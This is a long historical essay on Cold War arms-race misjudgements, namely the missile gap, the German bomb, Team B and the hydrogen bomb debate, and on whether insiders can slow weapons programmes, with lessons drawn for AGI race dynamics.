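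The agencies endorsed the panel's view of the pace in an estimate of November 1959. In February 1960 they approved another, the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, which projected how many launchers the Soviets would have. Major General James Walsh of the Air Force accepted that there was no crash programme, and his figure for mid-1961 was within the range his colleagues had agreed on, but he disagreed with them about Soviet aims. The majority thought Soviet leaders wanted enough missiles to deter an attack and to strike first if they had to. Walsh thought they wanted decisive superiority, so he projected 880 launchers by mid-1964, while the majority projected "at least 350, possibly more".

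The table shows each party's forecast or estimate of the number of Soviet launchers in mid-1961. The figures for August 1960 come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

| Date of estimate | Majority or CIA | Air Force | Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | about 140 |
| August 1960 | 150 | 200 | 50 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | at least 120 | "a few" |
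| September 1961 | 10–25 | about 50 | joined the majority |

The actual total was four. The Army and Navy were badly wrong in February 1960 but about right by June 1961, three months before the majority agreed with them.

There were good grounds for a lower figure well before then. In the spring of 1960, a working group from the military services and intelligence agencies reviewed about 95 suspected launch locations. The Air Force had withheld its list of suspected sites, and the committee chairman, an Air Force colonel, had to demand it from his own service. The group reported in April that the only operational site was the test range at Tyuratam, according to a history published by the US Department of Defense. CIA analysts had also consulted American contractors and worked out that building a force of 500 missiles might need up to 500,000 construction workers. They saw no sign of such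 an effort. The August estimate still projected 150 launchers ready by the following summer.

Politics made it hard to lower the estimate of Soviet missiles. In January 1960 Defence Secretary Thomas Gates told Congress that there was no missile gap, because the agencies now estimated what the Soviets intended to build instead of what they could build. Senators suspected that the administration had changed its method to suit its budget, and they questioned Allen Dulles, the CIA director, for most of a day. Parkinson and Potter think that the senators' disbelief influenced the next several estimates. Analysts had more reason to fear estimating too low, which could lead to another such hearing or a surprise attack, than estimating too high, which risked wasting money.

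### Photographs and a spy

New evidence changed the estimate after argument had failed to. An American satellite returned the first usable photographs of the Soviet Union in August 1960, and in December another photographed an ICBM site at Plesetsk. In May 1961 the CIA circulated a report from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence colonel who was spying for the United States and Britain. He said the missile gap was a hoax, and that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wanted to seem to have a huge programme when he had almost none. Photographs from that summer showed new launch complexes still under construction and nothing at many of the suspected sites.

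In September the agencies cut their figure to between 10 and 25, in the CIA's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). They now believed that Soviet leaders had decided around 1958 to deploy only a few of their bulky first-generation missiles and wait for a better one. Continued testing of the old missile had been the strongest evidence for mass deployment. The analysts were right that the missile flew well, but wrong to infer that the Soviets were deploying it in large numbers.

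The Air Force still put the number of Soviet ICBMs at about 50, partly because it took the Soviet Union's aggressive foreign policy as a sign of a substantial force. This reasoning was nearly circular, since fear of Soviet aggression rested partly on the supposed missiles.

### What Ellsberg learned

Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, was then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force. Haydn Belfield's 2022 essay *Are you really in a race?* draws on Ellsberg's memoir to describe the mood there. In his first summer, Ellsberg worked 70-hour weeks on how to deter a Soviet surprise attack. He and another young colleague did not join RAND's generous pension plan because they doubted they would live to collect a pension.

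In 1961 Ellsberg learned that the Soviets had four ICBMs and the United States had about forty. He was shaken most by what this implied about Soviet aims. The Soviets could have built many more in the three years since their first successful test, the only period when a surprise missile attack might have disarmed the United States, but they had chosen not to. Ellsberg concluded that there was almost no basis left for the assumption behind his and his colleagues' work, that the Soviets were seeking world conquest as Hitler had.

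Belfield follows Ellsberg in attributing the figure of four to the June 1961 estimate. That estimate was 50 to 100, and even the September estimate was higher than four. In an interview with The Real News, Ellsberg recalled a 1961 CIA figure of about 120, above the June range. He also said he had been told that General Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, believed there were 1,000 Soviet missiles. Ellsberg's inference about Soviet aims went somewhat too far. The agencies still thought Soviet leaders wanted several hundred launchers, and the force did grow, to 38 by mid-1962 and 91 by mid-1963.

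Belfield argues that secrecy prolonged the myth, because the agencies classified the new findings above Top Secret. That may explain why RAND analysts kept using old figures, but it explains less about the public debate. Joseph Alsop, a columnist who had promoted the gap, published the main finding of the September estimate within four days. In October Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, announced that the United States was ahead. Gilpatric later told the broadcaster WGBH that he and McNamara had reached that view by February or March.

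### Why the American build-up went on

In the autumn of 1961 McNamara, in *Recommended Long Range Nuclear Delivery Forces 1963–1967*, asked President Kennedy for 900 Minuteman missiles in underground silos by 1967, plus 100 on railway wagons. His plan would give the United States 363 ICBMs by mid-1963, when the Soviets turned out to have 91. McNamara knew that the "missile gap", the supposed Soviet lead, was false, and in the memorandum he credited the Soviets with only 25 to 50 launchers.

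However, McNamara tested his plan against the worst case, which was the Air Force's estimate. He wrote that if the Air Force was right and the Soviets had 850 ICBMs by mid-1964, the United States would have about 850 too. The Air Force had lost the argument over the estimate, but McNamara still used its figure as a benchmark. He also wanted to be able to hit Soviet bases and missile sites after an attack, to limit further damage to the United States, which gave him a list of up to 2,200 targets for 1967. Unlike the missile gap, that aim did not depend on the Soviets being ahead.

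Several of Kennedy's advisers objected. In *FY 1963 Defense Budget Issues*, Maxwell Taylor told the president in November that most of the reviewers thought the planned forces exceeded military needs, especially given the newer intelligence. The reviewers also wondered whether the forces might provoke a Soviet build-up. But 600 Minutemen were already on order, and much of the public believed safety required ever more missiles.

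Two years later the budget director, Kermit Gordon (1963), made a stronger case to President Johnson in *Additional adjustments in the Minuteman program*. McNamara's standard for deterrence was the ability to kill 30 per cent of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry after absorbing a first strike. By McNamara's own analysis, American forces could be expected to meet that standard in 1969 without a single Minuteman. Gordon still asked only to delay some of the missiles. He listed arguments against even a delay, including the difficulty of getting Congress and the public to accept a military budget with no further strategic build-up. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman launchers.

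The corrected estimate may still have helped to cap the programme below the 2,600 Minutemen the Air Force had wanted, but McNamara justified that limit mainly by diminishing returns. On his middle assumptions for 1967, the services' larger forces would destroy 79 per cent of Soviet urban industry, the same as his own. The new intelligence made the limit easier to defend, but there is little sign that it reduced what the government had already decided to buy.

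### The German bomb

The belief in a German atomic bomb began with people who feared the weapon. Leo Szilárd, a Hungarian-born physicist, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret for six years. After German scientists split the uranium atom, Szilárd and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in August 1939 to urge an American effort. Szilárd knew almost nothing about German plans, but he had good reason to think German physicists could lead the field.

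Roosevelt approved serious work on a bomb only in October 1941, after much British prodding. In June 1942 Germany decided against a full bomb project. Its experts thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and arms factories needed the materials and workers. Belfield adds that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not rule out that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. The two countries' serious efforts overlapped by about eight months, and most of the American spending came after Germany's decision.

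The Allies took much longer to find out that Germany had no large bomb programme. British intelligence doubted that there was one by early 1944, and papers captured in Strasbourg that November by an American scientific intelligence mission largely settled the question. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, over the news, but almost everyone else stayed. The project tested its bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. That month Szilárd organised a petition, signed by about 70 scientists, which recalled that they had begun the work as a defence against Germany. By then the bomb was almost ready to use, and the war with Japan was still going on.

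Belfield suggests that the scientists' advocacy brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade. That is possible, because a peacetime Congress would not readily have paid for such a project. But the British also pushed for it, which counts against giving Szilárd and his colleagues all the responsibility, and nobody can know what the Cold War would have produced without their advocacy.

### Team B

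Dissenters can also push an estimate up. In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then CIA director, let panels of outside experts see the intelligence agencies' evidence on Soviet forces and write a competing assessment. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the best known panel, usually called Team B, which assessed Soviet aims. Two of its members had earlier been on the sceptical side of the debate over Soviet missile strength. Paul Nitze had helped to announce in 1961 that the missile gap was in America's favour, and Daniel Graham, then an Army major, had sat on the 1960 group that found only one Soviet launch site.

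Team B had some grounds for suspicion, because American forecasts after the missile gap were often too low. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter showed in 1974 that the Pentagon had repeatedly underestimated how many ICBMs the Soviets would deploy during the 1960s. Team B argued that CIA analysts counted hardware, neglected what Soviet officers wrote about war, and assumed that the other side thought as Americans did. It concluded that Soviet leaders sought superiority and not just deterrence, which was close to the view General Walsh had stated in his 1960 footnote.

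Team B's concrete forecasts fared badly. It expected the Soviets to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but they had fewer than half that many. It found no evidence of a Soviet system for detecting submarines by means other than sound, and took this as a hint that one might already be in service. In 1983 the CIA concluded that Soviet weapons purchases had hardly grown since about 1976. Pipes's defenders reply that the main dispute was about doctrine, and that Warsaw Pact war plans made public after the Cold War did assume heavy use of nuclear weapons. Those plans support the claim that Soviet officers prepared to fight a nuclear war, but they do not show that Soviet leaders expected to win one.

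The official estimate of December 1976 was gloomier than earlier ones. CIA drafters said new evidence had already moved them in that direction, so Team B's contribution is uncertain. Team B's larger effect was probably political, because newspapers reported its conclusions within weeks and opponents of arms control used them for years. In 1960, the Army and Navy had been closer to the truth but had to wait for satellite evidence. Team B won support with much weaker evidence because many politicians already wanted to hear its message.

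### Checking that a race exists

Belfield wrote for people working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match humans at most intellectual tasks. He feared that well-meaning experts would one day support a crash programme because they believed that a dangerous rival was about to get there first. By a "sprint" he meant something on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which at its peak took 0.4 per cent of American national income in a year. His advice was to be highly confident that the rival is sprinting before joining one, to be wary when officials stress secrecy, and to remember that a sprint cannot succeed without its experts. To check on a rival, he suggested watching for researchers who stop publishing, tracking large computing facilities and following government spending. (For AI company staff in the United States, the estimate that matters most is how far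 behind Chinese developers are.)

Readers replied with several objections. One argued that Belfield was judging with hindsight. In 1939 a Nazi monopoly on the bomb was a real possibility, and its consequences would have been so terrible that even a modest chance justified the effort. A little algebra makes the point clearer. Let p be the probability that the rival is sprinting, D the damage from being beaten by a rival who is, and C the cost of sprinting for nothing. If sprinting would prevent the damage, it is worthwhile when

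pD > (1 − p)C, or equivalently p > C / (C + D)

If D is nine times C, the threshold is 10 per cent. An insider who shows that p is 30 per cent instead of 80 corrects a large error but doesn't change the decision, while lowering p from 15 per cent to 5 reverses it. Belfield accepted that the scientists were arguably right at the time, but he was troubled that the work continued after the facts came in. His advice to be highly confident of a rival sprint makes sense only if C is also very large. He thinks C is very large for AGI, because rushing could itself cause a catastrophe.

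Another reader asked whether Germany and the United States had not really been racing until 1942. Belfield replied that neither side was sprinting for most of that time, since large American funding began only in late 1941. The reader suggested that the lesson is to keep checking whether the race is still on. This fits the history better than a single check at the start, because an honest check in 1940 would have found a German programme.

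The most damaging objection was that Belfield had picked two famous mistakes in the same direction, which cannot show how often people who believe they are in a race are wrong. He mentioned other false alarms, including the "bomber gap" of the mid-1950s, but also an opposite error, when American officials expected the Soviets to take a decade to build an atomic bomb and the Soviets took four years. Belfield conceded that his cases could not establish a general pattern, and said he had meant them as a cautionary tale. They give insiders a reason to look for evidence about the rival without assuming that it will be reassuring.

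### When a better estimate changes policy

Once a programme is under way, people acquire reasons to want it that have nothing to do with the rival. If B is the value they attach to those reasons, the test for continuing becomes

pD + B > (1 − p)C

When B is larger than C, the programme survives even if p falls to zero. C also shrinks as the programme proceeds, because cancelling it cannot recover money already spent. By late 1944 the Manhattan Project had already incurred most of its costs, and there was a second enemy to use the bomb against. By late 1961 the Minuteman programme had a new list of targets and hundreds of missiles on order, and Congress expected more. The dissenters' facts were sound by then in both cases, but they came too late to have much effect.

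Correcting an estimate of what the rival is doing is most likely to work before contracts are signed, while fear of the rival is still the main argument for building. People who distrust the rival also have to believe the correction. President Nixon publicly renounced American biological weapons in 1969 and the United States destroyed its stock, yet the Soviet Union assumed that the Americans would cheat and built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Belfield notes that this programme created a lobby of officials and scientists, who helped shape what Soviet leaders believed about the threat.

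In 1961, satellite photographs convinced nearly everyone except the Air Force that the Soviet Union had fewer missiles than estimated, but the United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Insiders who prove that a rival's arsenal is smaller than estimated may then have to argue that the weapon is a bad idea whatever the rival is doing.

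## Advising against a weapon before it is built

In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, and several American scientists and politicians wanted to respond with a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, or "Super". This weapon uses an ordinary atomic (fission) bomb to set off the fusion of hydrogen nuclei, and could be up to 1,000 times as powerful. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, asked its General Advisory Committee for an opinion. In October all eight members who attended advised against the programme, regardless of what the Soviet Union was doing. Three months later President Truman ordered the work to go ahead.

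These advisers had advantages that few dissenters have. Most had held senior posts in wartime weapons research, the government had asked for their view, and nobody yet had a design that worked. Their defeat is therefore evidence against the idea that expert advice can stop a weapon if it comes early enough.

### What the advisers recommended

In its report of 30 October 1949, the General Advisory Committee opposed the Super but not nuclear weapons in general. It urged the AEC to study ways of producing more nuclear material and to speed up work on atomic weapons for the battlefield. It also supported the "booster", an atomic bomb that burns a little fusion fuel to make its main fuel explode more efficiently.

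Part of the committee's objection was technical. The design of the day needed tritium, a rare form of hydrogen, and making it took up reactor time that could have been used to make material for atomic bombs. Only a full test would show whether the Super worked. Even so, the committee thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of success within five years. Herbert York stressed that estimate in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) because critics had accused the committee of understating the weapon's prospects.

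The members also doubted that the Super was good value. Galison and Bernstein (1989), in *In Any Light*, describe how Lee DuBridge, a member who was president of Caltech, worked through the numbers that December. The area a bomb destroys grows only as the two-thirds power of its energy. A bomb with 1,000 times the energy therefore destroys

1,000^(2/3) = 100

times the area. Few targets were that large, and DuBridge thought about 30 atomic bombs would do the same job on any realistic one. Each Super would use up enough material and reactor time for eight atomic bombs. The advantage was therefore 30/8, or just under four, and he put it at two or three after allowing for other costs.

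The moral objection followed from the size of the bomb. Hardly any military target needed such a large explosion, so using the Super would mean destroying cities. The committee wrote that its use would go much further than the atomic bomb in "the policy of exterminating civilian populations". All eight members hoped to avoid developing the weapon and thought it wrong to commit to an all-out effort to build it then. They also wanted the government to release enough information to explain its decision to the public.

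### Two kinds of renunciation

The members disagreed about what the United States should promise. Six of them signed a majority annex saying that nobody should ever produce a super bomb. They were Robert Oppenheimer, the chairman, who had run the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos; James Conant, the president of Harvard; DuBridge; Hartley Rowe; Cyril Smith; and Oliver Buckley. They hoped that the United States could help limit the "totality of war" by setting an example and not building the bomb. They argued that if the Soviets used a super bomb, America's large stock of atomic bombs would be an adequate reply.

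The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi signed a minority annex. They called the Super, a proposed hydrogen bomb, "an evil thing considered in any light", but asked only that the president condemn it and invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it. Such a pledge could work without inspectors, because a country would have to test the bomb and others would probably detect the test.

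Galison and Bernstein note that neither group explained its disagreement with the other. Fermi and Rabi made renunciation conditional, which implied that the United States would need the Super if the Soviets got it, yet they also wrote that atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation. The committee had approved slow research on the Super since 1947, and its members did not explain why they now opposed even that. Robert LeBaron, a Pentagon official, could not see why anyone would make such a fuss about speeding up work already under way.

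The ambiguity caused trouble for Oppenheimer at the 1954 hearing that cost him his security clearance. He testified that the committee had not meant its opposition to be permanent. According to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, his questioner then read him the line about never producing a super bomb. Oppenheimer conceded that the annex opposed the programme itself, not just a crash effort.

Haste probably explains some of the confusion, because opinion on the committee shifted over a weekend and the members had no time to agree on a plan. Nine days before the report, Oppenheimer had written to Conant that it would be folly to oppose exploring the weapon. On the Saturday of the meeting, Fermi still thought the country had to explore it. Conant opposed it outright on moral grounds, and by Sunday the others had moved towards him. David Lilienthal, the AEC's chairman, believed that the committee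 might well have backed the bomb without Conant.

### The case for the Super

The physicist Edward Teller had been working on the hydrogen bomb since 1942. He told colleagues at Los Alamos that America's situation would be hopeless if the Soviets demonstrated one first. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley, began pushing for the bomb after the Soviet atomic test. On 10 October he and his colleague Luis Alvarez warned Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, that the Soviets might already be ahead.

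Their evidence was thin. They pointed out that the Soviet physicist Pyotr Kapitza was an expert on light elements, and that a country struggling to match America's atomic bombs had every reason to try for a bigger weapon. A week later McMahon told the AEC that there was reason to fear the Soviets had given the Super top priority. As in the missile gap, advocates treated an inference about what the Soviets might sensibly do as a reason to build.

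Lewis Strauss, one of the five AEC commissioners, wanted a hydrogen bomb effort comparable, if necessary, to the wartime atomic bomb project. He told Truman that a government of atheists was unlikely to give up the weapon on moral grounds. The Joint Chiefs of Staff said it would be "intolerable" for the Soviets to have the bomb if the United States did not. In January 1950 they estimated that it would cost only $100–200 million to find out whether the bomb was feasible, and argued that war itself was immoral, rather than any particular weapon. But General Omar Bradley, their chairman, had told the advisers that the bomb's main value was psychological, and LeBaron admitted that military analysts had not yet thought deeply about its use.

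McMahon answered the moral objection well by asking how one Super that scorched 1,000 square miles differed from 143 atomic bombs that destroyed the same area. The committee was open to this challenge because it had recommended more atomic weapons in the same report. DuBridge replied that if America's moral position was already bad, the country should try to improve it and not make it worse. His answer was reasonable, but it accepted that the two weapons might differ only in degree, which was a weak basis for saying that the Super should never be built.

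### Truman's decision

For a few weeks the dissenters seemed to be winning. On 9 November the AEC's commissioners split three to two against the Super. They normally took full responsibility for new weapons after consulting the Defence Department, but they referred this decision to the president. Their report to him is printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*.

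A written exchange between Strauss and the physicist Henry Smyth, one of the three opponents, exposed a weakness in the dissenters' case. Smyth agreed that the Soviets could probably build a Super and might well try. Strauss asked whether the United States could then do without one. "I don't know," Smyth wrote, before turning to the international situation that had produced the problem.

Truman asked three officials to advise him. Lilienthal opposed the bomb, Defence Secretary Louis Johnson supported it, and Secretary of State Dean Acheson held the deciding vote. Oppenheimer made his case to Acheson in private, but Acheson said afterwards that he could not see how anyone could persuade "a paranoid adversary" to disarm by example. Oppenheimer gave up his plan to appeal directly to the president. By late January, Smyth and another commissioner who had voted against the Super were wavering.

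On 31 January 1950 the three officials recommended going ahead at least as far as a test, with Lilienthal agreeing reluctantly. Acheson had wanted to put off any decision on producing the bomb, but he gave way when Johnson objected. The three then saw Truman for seven minutes, and he approved. The next day Truman learned that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, had spied for the Soviet Union. On 10 March he secretly approved preparations for production, although nobody yet knew how to make the bomb work.

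Galison and Bernstein call Truman's decision virtually inevitable, given his own inclinations, his worries about Congress and the public, and his trust in Acheson. They doubt that the physicists' arguments on either side were decisive. Many dissenters blamed the secrecy order that stopped them from speaking publicly. Polls at the time give that explanation only limited support, since 73 per cent of respondents favoured building the bomb, though about half wanted the government to seek an agreement with the Soviets first.

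The conditional pledge that Fermi and Rabi proposed was close to what that half wanted. It also partly answered Acheson, because it asked the Soviets to make the same promise. Karl Compton, a physicist who advised the Pentagon, told Truman that giving up the weapon without inspection was foolish, and critics could have said the same of the pledge. Only two of the eight advisers signed the proposal. If the whole committee had backed it, they could have argued that detecting tests was enough, and made the president explain why he would not ask the Soviets to agree.

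### When the design improved

For a year after Truman's decision, technical findings supported the dissenters. Calculations in 1950 by Fermi and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam suggested that the fusion reaction would die out. Estimates of the tritium required also rose. In November Gordon Dean, who had succeeded Lilienthal at the AEC, told Congress that building one hydrogen bomb might mean giving up 100 or 150 atomic bombs, whereas DuBridge had put the figure at eight. A panel under Oppenheimer concluded that the Super was a long-range project and unlikely to succeed within five years.

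In March 1951 Teller and Ulam proposed using the radiation from an atomic bomb to compress the fusion fuel. The new design made the Super look practical and fairly cheap, which removed the main technical objections. Most of the open opposition then faded, although the moral objection should have become stronger, since an affordable bomb of almost unlimited power is more dangerous than an expensive one that may not work. Oppenheimer later explained that when scientists see something "technically sweet", they do it first and argue about what to do with it afterwards.

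The technical and moral arguments against the Super had weakened each other. People who did not share Conant's moral objections had opposed it because of technical doubts, and they had no reason to remain opposed once those doubts were gone. The moral objections also made the technical advice suspect. In early 1951, when the calculations really were discouraging, Strauss complained that men who had first objected on moral grounds were now using scientific ones. He compared relying on them to giving a campaign to a commander who did not want to fight.

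Most of the leading dissenters helped the programme. Fermi went to Los Alamos in 1950 to work on the calculations with Ulam. Rabi consulted for a design group at Princeton, which Oppenheimer had encouraged, and in June 1951 Oppenheimer hosted the meeting at which the new design won support. Hans Bethe, a leading physicist outside the committee, had told the head of Los Alamos that developing the weapon was morally wrong. He agreed to consult after the Korean War began, still hoping the bomb would prove impossible, and joined the effort once the new design made it seem feasible. This was consistent with his earlier statement that he would help if the Soviets might get the bomb first.

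Teller and Bethe disagreed about how much the dissent had delayed the hydrogen bomb. Teller told the 1954 hearing that the bomb could have come about four years earlier if Oppenheimer had given the work moral support in 1945. Bethe said that after Truman's decision only technical ignorance had seriously delayed it. They could both be partly right, since they were talking about different periods. The laboratory had given the bomb little attention before 1950, for several reasons, and afterwards the lack of a good idea held up the work more than a shortage of people did.

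### The proposal to postpone the first test

A better plan came in 1952 from a panel on arms control that Acheson set up that spring. Its members included Oppenheimer, Allen Dulles of the CIA and Vannevar Bush, who had directed American weapons research during the war. To Acheson's surprise, the panel tried to stop the first full test of the Super, due that autumn, and proposed a ban on all such tests. No country could develop the bomb without testing it, so the ban would in effect have prohibited the weapon.

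This plan avoided several weaknesses of the 1949 report. It did not require the United States to renounce the weapon forever or to rely on its own example to persuade Stalin. It was also a specific request that Washington could make of Moscow before either side had shown that the bomb worked. If the talks failed, the United States could still go ahead with its test.

The panel found no support in the government. Even Smyth was now suggesting ways to exploit the test for psychological effect. Truman wanted a short delay, until after the presidential election on 4 November, to keep the bomb out of the campaign. But the AEC's advisers said even a brief postponement would be too wasteful, and the test took place on 1 November. Since even the president could not get a delay of a few days, the panel had little chance of getting one long enough for negotiations.

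### Could the United States have waited?

York argued that following the committee's advice would have been safe even if the Soviets had ignored America's restraint. He had worked on weapons himself as the first director of the Livermore laboratory, which the government set up after Teller pressed for a second weapons centre. According to Arms Control Wonk's *The Advisors* (2011), he wrote in his 1976 book that American policy had made the technological arms race move substantially faster than the country's security required.

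In York's counterfactual, the United States forgoes the Super but keeps improving boosters and large fission bombs. The Soviets at first proceed exactly as they did in reality, and the United States begins a crash programme only after they test a bomb that uses fusion.

| Date | Test | Yield in megatons | Type of device |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | American "Mike" | 10 | First Super, the size of a house |
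| Mid-November 1952 | American "King" | 0.5 | All-fission bomb |
| 12 August 1953 | Soviet "Joe 4" | Almost 0.5 | Mostly fission, with some fusion |
| 1 March 1954 | American "Bravo" | 15 | Super that an aircraft could carry |
| November 1955 | First Soviet Super | A few | Super that an aircraft could carry |

In York's scenario, the United States begins its response after Joe 4, the Soviet test of August 1953. According to the Nuclear Museum, an American panel under Bethe concluded that fusion supplied no more than 20 per cent of that bomb's power. The design could not be scaled up like the Teller-Ulam one, and York thought it would not have upset the nuclear balance. Wellerstein and Geist (2017), in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, caution against dismissing it, since an aircraft could drop it and it was about 20 times as powerful as the Nagasaki bomb. York's stronger point is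 that the United States would already have had King, which was at least as powerful. Bethe had originally suggested King as a substitute for the Super, so a practical alternative existed, although the advisers had not put one forward in 1949.

The American programme took 33 months to get from Truman's decision to Mike. Had it started in August 1953 and taken as long, it would have finished in May 1956, close to York's own latest date of April. He thought the work might have gone faster, perhaps finishing by September 1955, because computers had improved and the booster tests would have provided useful data. His two alternative histories are as follows.

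| | What happened | York's most probable case | York's worst plausible case |
|---|---|---|---|
| First American Super | November 1952 | September 1955 to April 1956 | September 1955 to April 1956 |
| First Soviet Super | November 1955 | 1957 or 1958 | November 1955 |
| American lead | 3 years | About 9 months to 3 years | From 2 months ahead to 5 months behind |

York's worst case is too optimistic in one respect. Mike was too big to be a usable weapon, while an aircraft could carry the Soviet bomb of 1955. The United States tested Bravo 49 months after Truman's decision. If it had started after Joe 4 and taken as long, it would have had a comparable bomb in September 1957, 22 months after the Soviets. York could reply that a later programme might have skipped Mike's liquid fuel and gone straight to a practical design. Even if it had not, the Soviets survived a lag of about the same length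 after Bravo.

The estimate also assumes that somebody would have found the Teller-Ulam design on schedule. Teller and Ulam had the idea while preparing for a 1951 test that the government had added in response to the Soviet atomic bomb. Bethe thought the idea was an unpredictable inspiration that came from a series of accidents. Teller saw it as a natural result of earlier work. If Bethe was right, the United States might have needed much longer than 33 months to catch up. Teller used his account to argue for an earlier programme, but it supports York's belief that the country could have waited better than Bethe's account does.

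Even a longer delay might not have been disastrous. In 1955 the United States had about 3,000 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union about 200, and American bombers had bases closer to their targets. DuBridge observed in 1949 that America's monopoly on the atomic bomb had not made the Soviets give in to its demands. A temporary Soviet monopoly on the Super would have been a smaller advantage, because the United States could still have destroyed Soviet cities with fission bombs. American leaders might still have panicked, as they later did over missiles, and York's calculations of military strength leave out that danger.

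### What the Soviets would have done

In his most probable case, York expected a slower Soviet programme because the Soviets would not have known from Mike that a much better design existed. Their scientists might also have learned something from Mike's fallout, though Soviet participants later said that they had bungled the analysis. Andrei Sakharov's ideas were the basis of both the 1953 and 1955 bombs, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Sakharov's H-bomb* (1990). The Soviets therefore did not need to copy Mike, though knowing that it had worked may have encouraged them to keep looking for a better design.

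In his memoirs, Sakharov wrote that Stalin and Lavrenti Beria, the secret police chief who oversaw the Soviet bomb project, already understood the weapon's potential and would have gone ahead even if the United States had held back. He thought they would have seen an American halt as either a trick or a sign of stupidity or weakness, and would have tried to take advantage of it. Sakharov worked on the weapons programme but did not make Soviet policy, so this was an informed judgement and not a record of what Stalin said.

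The historian David Holloway's research supports Sakharov's account of the programme's momentum. Holloway told the Nuclear Museum that he had interviewed Sakharov and Yulii Khariton, Oppenheimer's Soviet counterpart. His *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) treats the hydrogen bomb as the next step in an established Soviet programme and describes no Soviet debate like the American one. The dates also suggest that Truman did not start the Soviet effort. AIP's *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design*, a history of Sakharov's early career, records that Igor Tamm's group, which included Sakharov, began studying the hydrogen bomb in June 1948, 19 months before Truman's announcement. But York wrote that both countries gave the work high priority at about the same time, in late 1949 or early 1950, so Truman's decision could still have affected the pace of the Soviet work.

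This evidence weakens the majority's hope of restraining Stalin by example, but York's argument for waiting does not depend on that hope, because he had already assumed that the Soviets would continue. York's best outcome was a delay that lasted until Eisenhower and Khrushchev were in power and might agree to stop. He gave this much less than an even chance, and Sakharov's account makes it less likely still. In 1954, after worldwide protests over the Bravo test, Eisenhower did consider a pause in testing, but he reluctantly dropped the idea when the defence secretary, the Joint Chiefs and Strauss opposed it.

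American scientists may have had more influence on the Soviet programme in 1945 than in 1949. Soviet intelligence obtained an early American plan for the Super in 1945, most likely from Fuchs. That October, after the London *Times* had reported that much larger bombs were possible, Beria had an agent ask the Danish physicist Niels Bohr about them. By 1949 the Soviets had their own scientists and design, and would have kept both even if the United States had renounced the Super.

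The United States had been holding back before the debate began. By Teller's count, only three senior physicists worked on the Super between 1947 and 1949, for about 11 months combined. The Soviet hydrogen bomb work of 1948 began during that lull. But American leaders never announced the lull or asked for anything in return, so it doesn't show how Moscow would have responded to the pledge that Fermi and Rabi proposed.

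## Refusing to do the work, or leaving

Most of the leading scientists who advised against the hydrogen bomb in 1949 helped with it after President Truman overruled them. They could have refused instead. People refuse by resigning, turning down an assignment or a grant, or declining to join a project. Refusal doesn't require persuading anyone in charge, but it slows a project only if the project needs the people who refuse.

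### How much a departure slows the work

A simple formula gives a sense of scale. Suppose a laboratory's output varies as (research staff)^β. If β is 1, losing half the staff halves the output. If colleagues partly duplicate each other's work, or queue for the same equipment, β is lower and the loss is smaller. When a share s of the staff leaves and the employer replaces a fraction r of them, output falls by

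1 − (1 − s(1 − r))^β

The table sets β at 0.5.

| Share who leave | Share of leavers replaced | Fall in output | Extra time for a year's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 0.5% | 2 days |
| 5% | None | 2.5% | 9 days |
| 30% | 80% | 3% | 11 days |
| 30% | None | 16% | 10 weeks |

These numbers are illustrative because the value of 0.5 for β is assumed rather than measured. With β at 1, the bottom row would show a loss of 30 per cent and a delay of 22 weeks. With either value, the share of leavers who are replaced matters about as much as the number who leave. An employer that can fill four in five of the vacant posts removes roughly four-fifths of the damage.

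The formula also treats researchers as interchangeable. The hydrogen bomb programme lacked a workable idea more than it lacked staff, so losing Stanislaw Ulam in 1950 might have set it back more than losing a third of the laboratory. On the other hand, the people who object may be doing work the project doesn't need.

Automating research makes it harder for staff to slow a laboratory by refusing to work or leaving. Suppose AI systems do half of a laboratory's research and can take on any of the rest. If 30 per cent of the staff leave, the laboratory loses only 15 per cent of its labour, and a year's work takes about four weeks longer instead of ten. If the systems do 90 per cent of the research, the delay is less than six days. But if the systems still rely on a few people to choose experiments or check results, those few could hold up more work than before.

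### One physicist leaves Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the British team at Los Alamos in January 1944. He worked on the atomic bomb only because he feared Germany would build one. In March, General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, remarked over dinner that the project's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat remembered this as a betrayal of an ally whose soldiers were dying by the thousand every day. In October, James Chadwick, the head of the British team, told him Germany was not working on a bomb. Rotblat asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

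Holdren's *Retrospective* calls Joseph Rotblat the only scientist who left the Manhattan Project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail to build an atomic bomb. The Americans tested their bomb less than seven months after he left. One departure from such a large project had no realistic chance of slowing it.

Rotblat asked other scientists, before and after he left, why they had stayed. Most often they said they were curious whether their calculations were right, and they thought the debate about using the bomb should begin after the test. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and meant to oppose its use once peace came. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought these scientists together were a minority, and that most of the staff were content to let others decide.

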